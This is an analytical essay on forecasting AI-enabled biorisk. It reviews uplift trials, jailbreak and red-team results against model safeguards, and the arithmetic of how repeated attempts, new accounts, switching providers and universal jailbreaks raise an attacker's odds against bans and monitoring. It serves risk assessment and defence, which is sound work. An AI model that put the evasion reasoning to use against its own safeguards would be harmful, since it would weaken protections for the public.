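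These limits apply only to what the trial measured. It lasted eight weeks, in half-day sessions, while Righetti's threshold allows three months. People who kept trying for a year could do better, as the experts he surveyed expected. But the trial supplied a working laboratory and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one project, so its success rates are probably higher than the share of beginners who could build a virus by themselves.

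### Novices at a computer

Computer-based tasks gave a very different result with models of the same generation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one long task each under one of the two conditions. The questions came from eight sets of biology tests, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

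Zhang and colleagues report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but these figures are odds ratios. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. That is still a large gain, and even the lower end of the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect. But ten people answered most of the written questions, so the study is better evidence about a wide range of questions than about a wide range of people.

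On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts who used the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with AI also beat the experts on a test about human pathogens, but not on one about molecular biology.

In most of these tests, however, the models did better alone than novices did with their help, so the novices seem to have lost some of what the models got right. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, while novices who could consult the models scored 25.3%. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include a condition in which the AI works alone, so that readers can tell whether people add anything to the model's answer.

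AI also made no clear difference on a long virology design task. People scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the method. They suspect this removed most of AI's advantage, because participants no longer had to find the right source. A mistake in the instructions and some refusals by the models also make the result harder to interpret. If the researchers are right, much of the uplift in other tasks may come from help with finding information, which matters less to an attacker who already has a good source.

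Two studies from 2024 found much smaller effects on written work. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), an OpenAI study of 100 people found at most a mild, non-significant gain in accuracy from GPT-4. A red-team exercise by the research organisation RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans made with and without AI. Both studies used models now several generations old, so they are useful as history but should barely affect a forecast made today.

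### Trials with experts

Anthropic has also tested experts, and reports the results in its system cards, which describe its models' abilities and risks. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which PhD-level biologists worked on a plan for reconstructing a virus. Those with the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with the internet alone. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, a statistically significant difference. The assessors judged that even the best plans were not fully viable.

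Ratios can understate how much AI helps experts relative to novices, because the two groups started from very different levels. The experts' score rose from 0.37 to 0.64, or 1.7-fold, while novices' scores on written tests rose by a much larger factor. A group that scores 0.37 without AI can improve at most 2.7-fold before reaching a perfect score, while a group that starts at 5% could improve 20-fold. In points, the experts gained 27 and the novices on the virology test gained about 23.

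The system cards are weaker evidence than the Active Site trial in some respects. The company that sells the model ran the studies, which had few participants, and those participants wrote plans instead of carrying them out. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that recent models help experts write better plans, but nobody has shown how often a better plan leads to success in a laboratory.

### Why the results differ

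| Who did what | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices completed the core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |
| Novices grew cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.2 |
| Novices designed a virology method, with the key paper supplied | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 |
| Novices answered questions about pathogens | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 |
| Novices answered virology questions | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 |
| PhD-level biologists wrote a plan | 37% | 64% | 1.7 |

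The laboratory figures are shares of people who succeeded, while the others are average scores, which could explain part of the gap. Someone whose test score rises from 10% to 40% may still be unable to complete a whole task. A laboratory procedure with several stages usually fails if one stage fails, so an AI system can help with most stages without increasing the number of people who complete the procedure.

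The type of task probably matters more. A novice who doesn't understand a virology question can get full marks by copying the model's answer. To grow a healthy cell culture, the novice has to judge what they see, describe it to the model, and carry out the advice correctly. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos show manual techniques.

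This seems to support the common belief that tacit knowledge protects against misuse by amateurs. But *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argues that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. The paper draws on the team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

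The trial gives them some support. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Most people in both groups failed to assemble DNA, which depended heavily on choosing the right materials. The models should have been able to help with that choice, but Rodriguez and colleagues, whose team also includes SecureBio staff, found that the models had recommended the wrong assembly method and the wrong fragments. Still, about 95% of the participants failed to complete the core tasks, and the evidence shows only that manual skill was not the whole obstacle.

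Users' skill with AI could also explain part of the gap. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether something looks wrong. Participants' use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens.

Both novice studies used models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so model date explains little of the difference between the two studies. It matters much more when a forecaster compares either study with the 2024 studies or the Mythos Preview trial.

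### Did the fears run ahead of the evidence?

The laboratory trial can be read as evidence that experts had been too worried, because they had seen models outscore virologists and assumed that novices could use that knowledge. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, wrote in a post for METR that the result suggests the current risk is lower than most experts had inferred from benchmarks. AI produced no measurable increase in the number of participants who finished, even though they had a fully equipped laboratory, did not have to hide from the police and used models without safety classifiers.

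The best reply to this reading is that the trial found faults that developers can fix. The models on sale in mid-2025 gave wrong advice about DNA, but that is not a permanent limit on what beginners can do with AI. The AI group also got further through most of the steps, as one would expect if AI were beginning to help but not yet enough for people to finish. A forecaster who lowered their estimate because of the trial should therefore be ready to raise it again as the advice improves.

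Other people argue that novices were the wrong group to test, or that these novices used the models badly. The computer study strengthens this argument, since its participants scored below the models they consulted. In his post, Righetti also accepts that a trial may underestimate what a model can do in the real world, because people are slow to learn new systems and other companies may take months to build good tools around them.

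The problem with this defence is that the original fear was about unskilled people. If they use AI badly, that is a reason to worry less about them. Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which suggests that too little use was not the only problem. This comparison isn't decisive, because people who run into trouble may ask for more help. But someone who would have treated a large gain as proof of danger cannot dismiss the small one by blaming the participants. Under Bayes' rule, their forecast must fall at least a little.

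The first reading seems mostly right for novices using mid-2025 models. AI probably helped them a little, and very large gains are unlikely. The objections are much stronger when people use the same trial to forecast what experts could do, or what anyone could do with later models.

### Novices or experts

AI systems can probably help a specialist who lacks one skill some time before they can guide a beginner through an entire project. If so, a trial of novices gives a late warning. Past attackers were often not novices. People with graduate degrees ran Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters.

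The argument for studying novices is that there are many of them. Even if very few people want to cause an epidemic, giving a much larger population the ability to cause one could add many potential attackers.

Righetti's model shows how both arguments can be right. Small or moderate uplift adds more risk when experts get it, while very large uplift adds more when novices do. PhDs already account for most of the model's baseline risk. If AI doubled their technical ability and changed nothing else, the yearly probability of an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 0.27%. Doubling it for everyone except PhDs would raise the probability only to about 0.19%. But the PhDs' ability starts at 20%, so it can rise at most fivefold, which would bring the probability to about 0.6%. The graduates start at 1%, so their ability could in principle rise 100-fold, which would bring the probability above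 3%.

This makes the lack of laboratory trials with experts a serious gap. In the post for METR, Righetti calls for researchers to start piloting such trials now, but he expects them to be much harder than his own. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new. Experts also differ from one another far more than beginners do. Researchers could reduce the effect of these differences by having each expert do one task with AI and a comparable task without it, in random order, and then comparing each person's two results.

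### Trials with newer models

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. The closest substitute is work by Rodriguez and colleagues, who found that a 2026 model recommended the correct DNA fragments and method where earlier models had failed. That removes one known obstacle, but it doesn't show how many more people would finish, because a participant given the right advice would still have had to carry it out and then produce the virus.

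The trial used mid-2025 models, which greatly weakens it as evidence about current risk. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether 2026 models triple a novice's odds of success. If they do, the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that mid-2025 models already did and a 70% chance that those earlier models had no effect. If 2026 models have no effect, the forecaster assumes the earlier ones had none either. The likelihood ratio against a tripling then falls from 6.1 to about 1.3. A forecaster who began with a 30% belief in a tripling would lower it to about 24%, whereas the same result from a trial of current models would lower it to 7%.

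New trials will have trouble keeping up with new models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which developers released four new leading models. In the post for METR, Righetti proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict what people can do. He thinks the main obstacle is finding capable staff, not money, since a trial costs roughly as much as building a leading biology benchmark.

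Repeating the trial might again be inconclusive. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need roughly 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as Active Site had, for a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They would need fewer if they gave participants more time, so that more of them finished, or if they made progress through the steps the main measure. Active Site's results make this planning easier because researchers now know roughly how many novices succeed without AI.

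## Tests of safeguards

The beginners in Active Site's trial used models without safety classifiers. An attacker using an ordinary commercial product must first get past refusals, filters and monitoring, and safeguard tests measure how difficult that is. Testers report this as a share of dangerous questions refused, a failure rate per attempt, hours of expert work or a price in dollars, and a model can look strong on one measure and weak on another.

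### Refusals, failure rates, hours and prices

The simplest tests ask the model for something dangerous. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, specialists with doctorates wrote 398 biology prompts that a model should refuse to answer for the general public, and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Across the 52 models tested, refusal rates on the dangerous prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. SecureBio has not yet added deliberate attempts to get around refusals, so the score measures how a model responds to someone who asks plainly and gives up when refused. Righetti's attackers, who work on a virus for at least a month, would presumably be more persistent.

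Failure rates per attempt apply to people who try harder to get past safeguards. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, succeed against each new model. In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%. Gray Swan collects attacks through public competitions, so these rates are closer to what a practised attacker would achieve than to what a beginner would.

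Attack success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models at Cisco, which sells security products. Single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model. When the attacker could adapt over a conversation, the range was 8% to 88%. The models also ranked differently on the two tests, so a forecaster can't convert one rate into the other with a fixed multiplier.

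AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of harmful requests. For biological misuse, the time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two leading systems released six months apart. The experts broke the earlier system using a weakness that was already public, but they needed a new attack for the later one. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer. Still, it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

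Protection is also uneven across subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, Davies (2025) gave jailbreak times of about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. A strong result in biology should therefore do little to lower a forecast of fraud risk.

The price of breaking a model's safeguards is easier to compare with an attacker's means. The research organisation FAR.AI reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that breaking the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks it tried. That price would not deter anybody in Righetti's model, which includes only people who can afford laboratory equipment.

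xAI reports a much better result for the next version, Grok 4.6. On a set of biological tasks, it was the strongest model at refusing disguised and hazardous requests while still completing routine work, and the only one to score above 50% on both. The two findings don't conflict. They concern different versions and different tests, and a score a little above 50% would still leave many hazardous tasks unrefused.

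Results also go out of date quickly. Over three months, SecureBio saw refusals of dangerous prompts rise by almost 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and fall for GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20. A forecaster should record the date of a safeguard test as well as the model's name.

### From one attempt to a hundred

A failure rate of 1.4% sounds low, but attackers can try again. If every attempt has the same chance p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, then

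chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1.4% and 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.986^100, or 24%. The attacker therefore has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

That calculation assumes that failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. If each failure instead carries a 5% chance of a lasting ban, any given attempt has a 1.4% chance of succeeding and a 4.93% chance of ending in a ban (5% of 98.6%). Otherwise the attacker tries again. The chance of succeeding before being banned is then 1.4/(1.4 + 4.93), or about 22%, even with unlimited attempts.

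| Failure rate per attempt | Success within 10 attempts, no bans | Success within 100 attempts, no bans | Success before a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 13% | 76% | 22% |
| 2.9% | 25% | 95% | 37% |
| 6.2% | 47% | over 99% | 57% |

Bans also make a better filter more valuable. If a developer halves the success rate per attempt from 1.4% to 0.7%, an attacker who faces no risk of a ban still has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 97% chance in 500. With the ban risk, halving the rate nearly halves the attacker's chance, from 22% to 12%.

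The 5% is invented. Anthropic's study of the accounts it banned shows that companies do ban people, but to estimate the chance that a malicious attempt leads to a ban, a forecaster would also need to know how many attempts went unpunished.

### When attempts are not independent and bans do not last

In one of Gray Swan's public competitions, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's protections. Only 1,179 people, or 26%, succeeded at least once, and they averaged 133 successes each. If everyone had made just 100 independent attempts, each with a 2.8% chance of success, 94% would have succeeded at least once. Some of the people who never succeeded probably left after a few messages. But skill must also have varied a great deal, and a person who has found one method that works can use it again.

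Such differences can change the forecast considerably. Suppose 10% of attackers succeed on 14% of their attempts and the other 90% never succeed. The average rate is still 1.4%, but after 100 attempts only about 10% of attackers have succeeded, compared with 76% if every attempt independently had a 1.4% chance. Even if each failed attempt carries a 5% risk of a ban, about three quarters of the skilled minority succeed before being banned. The average rate therefore matters less to the forecast than whether the people who want to cause an epidemic are likely to be in that minority.

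A ban may also not last. If the company cannot connect a new account to the old one, the attacker can start over. If each account has a 22% chance of success, three accounts give a 53% chance of at least one success and ten give 92%. The attacker can also move to another company, which may not know about the ban.

How many requests a jailbreak works on can matter more than how often attackers find one. Suppose a project needs ten dangerous answers, and the attacker has to break the safeguard separately for each one. If the chance of success before a ban is 22% each time, the chance of getting all ten is about 1 in 4 million. With a universal jailbreak, the method that gets the first answer also gets the other nine, so the chance stays near 22% unless monitoring catches the attacker later. A single forbidden answer is therefore weak evidence about whether an attacker could complete a long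 project, even if the answer is alarming.

### A campaign that finds nothing

If a team searches for N hours and finds no failure, the rule of three applies here too, with hours in place of years. Assuming failures turn up at a constant rate, the 95% upper bound on that rate is 3/N per hour, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the bound is 0.003 per hour, or one failure every 333 hours. Whether that is reassuring depends on how many hours real attackers would spend. If the true rate were at the bound, attackers who spent a total of 1,000 hours would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

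The bound is pessimistic. For a central estimate, the forecaster can use the Jeffreys prior. If attackers spend T hours, their chance of at least one success is then 1 − √(N/(N + T)).

| Attackers' total hours after 1,000 clean hours of testing | Chance of success at the upper bound | Chance of success with the Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 29% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | 70% |

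One person working full time for a month spends about 160 hours, which gives a 7% chance of a success with the Jeffreys prior. That would be fairly reassuring if lone attackers had to find every weakness themselves, but hobbyists also search for weaknesses, and some publish what they find. If each message in Gray Swan's competition took a minute to write, the participants spent about 95,000 hours on 26 models, or more than 3,600 hours per model. The chance of a success in that time is about 54%. An attacker who can copy a published method needs very little time, as AISI's 10-minute result illustrates.

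These calculations treat all hours as equally productive. An expert's hour is probably worth many of a novice's, so if the attackers are amateurs, 1,000 hours of expert testing should rule out more than the table shows. But ten testers who all use the same approach provide much less than ten times the evidence of one. The clean hours also provide little evidence about attacks that the testers didn't know how to try, including any invented after the campaign ends.

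### Why a failure can be good news

Attackers can no longer exploit a failure once testers have found it and the developer has repaired it. The failure should also affect what a forecaster believes about the remaining weaknesses.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a safeguard is equally likely to have one broad weakness or five, and that a test campaign has a 50% chance of finding each weakness. Before the test, the expected number of weaknesses is three.

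| Weaknesses found | Expected number left if nobody repairs them | Expected number left after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 3.0 |

Finding and repairing one weakness leaves slightly fewer, on average, than finding none. When the campaign finds exactly one, there is a 76% chance that it was the only one, in which case none remain after the repair. A campaign that finds none leaves at least one in place. Finding two proves that the safeguard began with five, so three remain even after both are repaired. The example assumes that every safeguard has at least one weakness, which fits AISI's record so far.

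The benefit depends on the quality of the repair. If a developer blocks only the exact attack in the test report, attackers can still use close variants. A wider block also catches harmless requests. Anthropic accepted that trade-off for Claude Fable 5 by enlarging the "safety margin" of its classifiers, the range of harmless and low-risk requests that they block as a precaution. The best way to check a repair is to have the same testers try again, with freedom to vary the attack. Repairs to an open-weight model can't change the copies that people have already downloaded.

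A forecaster should raise a misuse forecast when tests find a safeguard failure that remains unrepaired in a capable model the public can use. If the developer repairs the failure before release, the forecast may stay the same or fall.

### From a failed safeguard to residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. A safeguard failure adds to it only if the model has a dangerous ability. Somebody who completely defeated the safeguards of a mid-2025 model would have had no more help than Active Site's AI group, which showed no gain on the core tasks. Even a universal jailbreak of one of those models should hardly change the forecast of an epidemic caused by a novice, but a jailbreak could change the forecast much more for an expert or a later model.

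The failure must also produce usable help. The evidence on the strongest attacks is worrying, because AISI found that its universal jailbreaks produced answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. AISI also warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. Homeland Security News Wire's *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot benchmark by Tech Against Terrorism in which almost one third of responses gave meaningful help to people preparing terrorist activity. Before using that share, a forecaster would want to know how much of the help a search engine could have supplied.

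To succeed, an attacker must also avoid detection until it is too late to stop them. Long projects give monitors many chances to notice. If they have a 10% chance each week, an attacker goes unnoticed for 20 weeks only about 12% of the time. Few published tests measure detection. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a GovAI report, says current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and don't cover the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release. It also recommends separate results for each way a company offers a model, since the protections may differ. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, perhaps the most critical open question about OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT Agent is how quickly and effectively the company can detect and stop a malicious user.

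Because most tests leave out monitoring, their failure rates probably overstate how often an attacker would complete a long project on a well-run service. They may understate that rate for a version of the same model with fewer protections.

Finally, the attacker must have no easier alternative. The yearly risk of an epidemic given earlier was 1.0% if AI gave large uplift and 0.2% if it didn't, so safeguards on AI can reduce the risk by at most 0.8 percentage points. Suppose 60% of attackers get past a model's safeguards, 70% of those get help as good as an unprotected model's, and monitoring misses half of the attackers who get that help. Then 21% of attackers get the full benefit, and the risk is 0.2% plus 21% of 0.8%, or about 0.37%.

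The next table adds the chance that an attacker uses an equally capable model with no effective safeguards. The last column shows what happens if the developer makes its own safeguards ten times harder to get past.

| Chance that the attacker uses an unprotected equivalent | Risk if 60% get past the safeguards | Risk if 6% do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37% | 0.22% |
| 50% | 0.68% | 0.61% |
| Certain | 1.0% | 1.0% |

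The improvement removes most of the remaining AI risk if attackers have no substitute, but it reduces the total by only about a tenth if half of them have one. These inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. A forecaster who reads that one company has greatly strengthened its protections has to find out what other companies offer before lowering the forecast.

### How many months a strong safeguard buys

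A closed model with weak protections can substitute for a better-protected one, but open-weight models are the more lasting problem. Even the most cautious open-weight model in SecureBio's comparison refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the safeguards of recent open-weight models barely hindered the testers.

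Closed developers still have a lead in ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones on its general capability index by an average of four months since January 2026. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026, at the upper end of AISI's estimate of four to seven. AISI found a lag of four months on self-contained tasks and seven on simulated networks. It considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer networks than tasks.

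It is less clear that the gap is closing. In AISI's tests of hacking, it has narrowed since 2025, but Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap rose from about three months in October 2025 to about four in May 2026. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and warns against applying it to other abilities. No comparable estimate exists for practical help with biology, though open-weight models have already passed the experts in written knowledge of virology.

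Suppose a closed model with a dangerous new ability appears on 1 January, its safeguards are perfect, and an open-weight equivalent follows six months later. Using the earlier risks of 0.2% a year without access to the ability and 1.0% with it, the forecast for that calendar year is 0.6%, compared with 1.0% if the closed model had no safeguards. If the lag is four months, the forecast is 0.73%. Over five years, six months of protection reduces the total only from about 5.0% to 4.6%, so the same safeguard justifies a proportionally much smaller revision to a five-year forecast than to a one-year forecast.

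The six months reduce risk more if others use them to prepare. AISI's trends report mentions the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when attackers can use it. If governments and companies used that time to lower the later risk from 1.0% to 0.6% a year, the five-year total would be about 2.8%. Most of that reduction would come from their preparations, which a safeguard test doesn't measure.

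In hacking, the preparation would have to be fast. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. Switching to an open model also costs an attacker little. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

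Some attackers may not switch to an open-weight model, because many people use the product they already know. The former Boko Haram members described using major AI systems. Safeguards on popular products can still stop such people after an open-weight equivalent exists, so the chance of substitution should be below 100%, though well above zero. Policy doesn't yet seem likely to lower it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary review covers the hacking risks of certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far.

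### The experts' forecast with safeguards

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 specialists how likely a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was in 2028. Their median forecast rose from a baseline of 0.3% to 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and fell to 0.4% when a set of protective measures was added. The assumed effect of AI was far larger than the Active Site trial found.

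According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, those measures were safeguards against jailbreaks, a requirement that leading models have closed weights, and laws in major economies requiring sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their customers and orders. The institute's list of key findings omits the closed-weights requirement, so someone who reads only that list would think the experts had assumed fewer measures than they did.

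The AI measures and the screening together remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that AI had added, or about 89%, but the forecast doesn't show how much of this reduction the experts attributed to each. If the two were equally effective and worked independently, each would leave about 32% of the added risk, and the AI measures alone would bring the forecast down to about 0.6%. If the experts were relying almost entirely on the screening, the AI measures alone would leave the forecast near 1.25%. Screening could also stop attackers who never used AI, which would lower the original 0.3% and mean that even less of the reduction came from safeguards on models.

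*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, treats safeguards on models and oversight of DNA synthesis as two separate choke points. The center doubts that screening DNA orders against lists will keep up with advances in AI.

The figures are also medians, and the expert in the middle of one ranking may not be in the middle of the other, so the typical expert's own reduction could differ from 0.85 points.

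The 0.4% figure is hard to use today mainly because it assumes closed weights. In late 2026 capable open-weight models are freely available, and their developers cannot recall them. A forecaster who thinks AI has reached the ability described in the experts' scenario should therefore start nearer to 1.25% than to 0.4%, and lower the figure only for protections that still work when the attacker can download a model.

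## How forecasters changed their estimates when shown results

A conditional forecast is partly a forecaster's prediction of what they will believe if a certain result arrives. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute let readers compare such predictions with what happened. In the first, AI passed a test that experts had associated with much higher risk, years earlier than they expected. In the second, people forecast the outcome of Active Site's laboratory trial, learned the real outcome, and then re-estimated the risk of an outbreak.

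### A threshold that AI passed early

In the first study, by Williams and colleagues, specialists judged the effect of safeguards. Its 46 experts, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters also considered 13 abilities that AI might acquire. The experts' median forecast of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 1.5% when they assumed that AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test in the first quarter of 2026. Some other abilities raised the forecast by a similar amount, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

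Anyone who puts the risk at 1.5% if AI matches the team, but only 0.3% overall, must think the chance of a match is at most 20%, since 20% of 1.5% already makes up the whole 0.3%. The experts did think a match unlikely, and most expected AI to reach this level between 2030 and 2040. But the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025. AI had probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

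TIME reported in its headline on the study that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. That figure depends on the assumption that the experts would have raised their estimates from 0.3% to 1.5% once they heard about o3, which nobody has checked. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, before the o3 result. The institute told TIME it planned to question the same experts again, but it does not appear to have published the answers by late 2026.

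### What 77 people expected from the laboratory trial

For the second study, Parry and colleagues recruited 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Before the trial's results were known, they asked these participants to predict what share of beginners in each trial group would complete all three core tasks.

| Median forecast | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
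| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest to the actual success rates, but the virologists' main error was about laboratory work rather than AI. They greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed with the internet alone. Their two medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The trial found a ratio of about 0.8, so on this measure the virologists were closer. In percentage points, the superforecasters' implied gain of eight was slightly better than the virologists' ten. (The difference between two medians need not match the difference that a typical person had in mind, so these comparisons are rough.)

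The ranking of the forecaster groups is also less certain than it appears in the table. Parry and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups. The closest was the virologists' higher forecast for the AI group, with a p-value of 0.065. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the answers, the order of superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists held in more than 75% of the samples, which leaves considerable room for chance. All of these forecasts also concern a single trial, so someone who misjudged how hard it is to assemble DNA would have been wrong about both groups in the trial.

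Evidence from other subjects makes the superforecasters' advantage more believable. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* describes the exceptional calibration of the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence research agency. Forecasts are well calibrated when, for example, events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. The team credited its results partly to training and to working in groups. The paper also mentions practised forecasters on the website Metaculus who seem to have outperformed infectious disease modellers on several COVID-19 questions.

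None of this shows that superforecasters are better at judging the risk of a deliberate epidemic, where there are no outcomes to score forecasts against. In the 2022 tournament that Williams analysed, they generally gave lower forecasts of catastrophic biological risk than experts. The exception was natural pathogens, where the median forecast was 1% for superforecasters and 0.85% for experts. A habit of giving low numbers would have made forecasts more accurate in the laboratory trial, where the true numbers were low, but less accurate on the virology test, where both groups expected AI to take years longer than it did.

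Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would answer difficult virology questions, then overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. A forecaster can't correct both errors by becoming generally more or less worried. The errors are reasons to expect AI to pass written tests sooner and to treat each pass as weaker evidence that it will help beginners in the lab.

### From 0.3% to 0.2%

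In the first round, the median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. A quarter of the 77 respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, a difference of at least 200-fold. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

The direction of the change is unlikely to be random. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had each been equally likely to go up or down, a split as uneven as 26 to nine would occur less than 1% of the time. The size of the change is much less certain. Parry and colleagues say in a footnote that the starting median was 0.3% for the 65 people who answered twice and that one of their charts shows 0.2% for the full sample, but elsewhere they give 0.3% for the full sample too. If the footnote is right, leaving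 out 12 people changed the median by as much as the trial did.

Parry and colleagues also looked separately at the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions about the trial, ten of them superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median forecast fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. Six lowered their forecasts, eight kept them the same and one raised theirs. Of the other 50 people, 20 lowered their forecasts, the same 40% share. We would expect people who had predicted the trial well to learn less from it and revise less often, so the equal shares could mean that something besides the trial result influenced the answers, although 15 people are too few to say much.

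Respondents may have revised their estimates partly because they saw one another's forecasts along with the results. The middle half of the answers covered a notably narrower range in the second round, and Parry and colleagues suggest that both the trial and the shared forecasts contributed to this. Sharing the forecasts could have narrowed the range on its own. If everyone had moved halfway towards the original median, the lower quartile would have risen from 0.005% to about 0.15% and the upper quartile would have fallen from 1% to 0.65%, even if nobody had learned anything about biology. The closer agreement is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts became more accurate.

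The fall in the median is harder to explain as movement towards the middle, because people who move that way come from above and below in roughly equal numbers and leave the median where it is. But the people with high forecasts may have been more willing to move, and the study can't rule that out because it had no control group that answered the second survey without seeing the trial results. Three months also passed between the surveys, long enough for respondents to read about new models or change their minds for unrelated reasons. A better design would divide respondents at random, show everyone the shared forecasts, and show the trial results to only half. With 65 people, though, each half would have had only about 32, too few to detect a change of this size reliably.

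### How they would react to a larger effect

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to forecast the risk if somebody repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, a fivefold uplift, the median risk forecast would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If 50% succeeded at the core tasks, it would be 1.3%. All three groups of respondents gave higher forecasts when the hypothetical success rate was higher.

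A fivefold gain in laboratory skill would only slightly more than double the forecast, because much of the risk doesn't depend on AI helping beginners. Other surprising test results move the forecast little for the same reason. Respondents saw a much closer connection between the trial and a beginner's ability to make influenza virus, and they lowered their forecasts of that ability more sharply when they saw the results.

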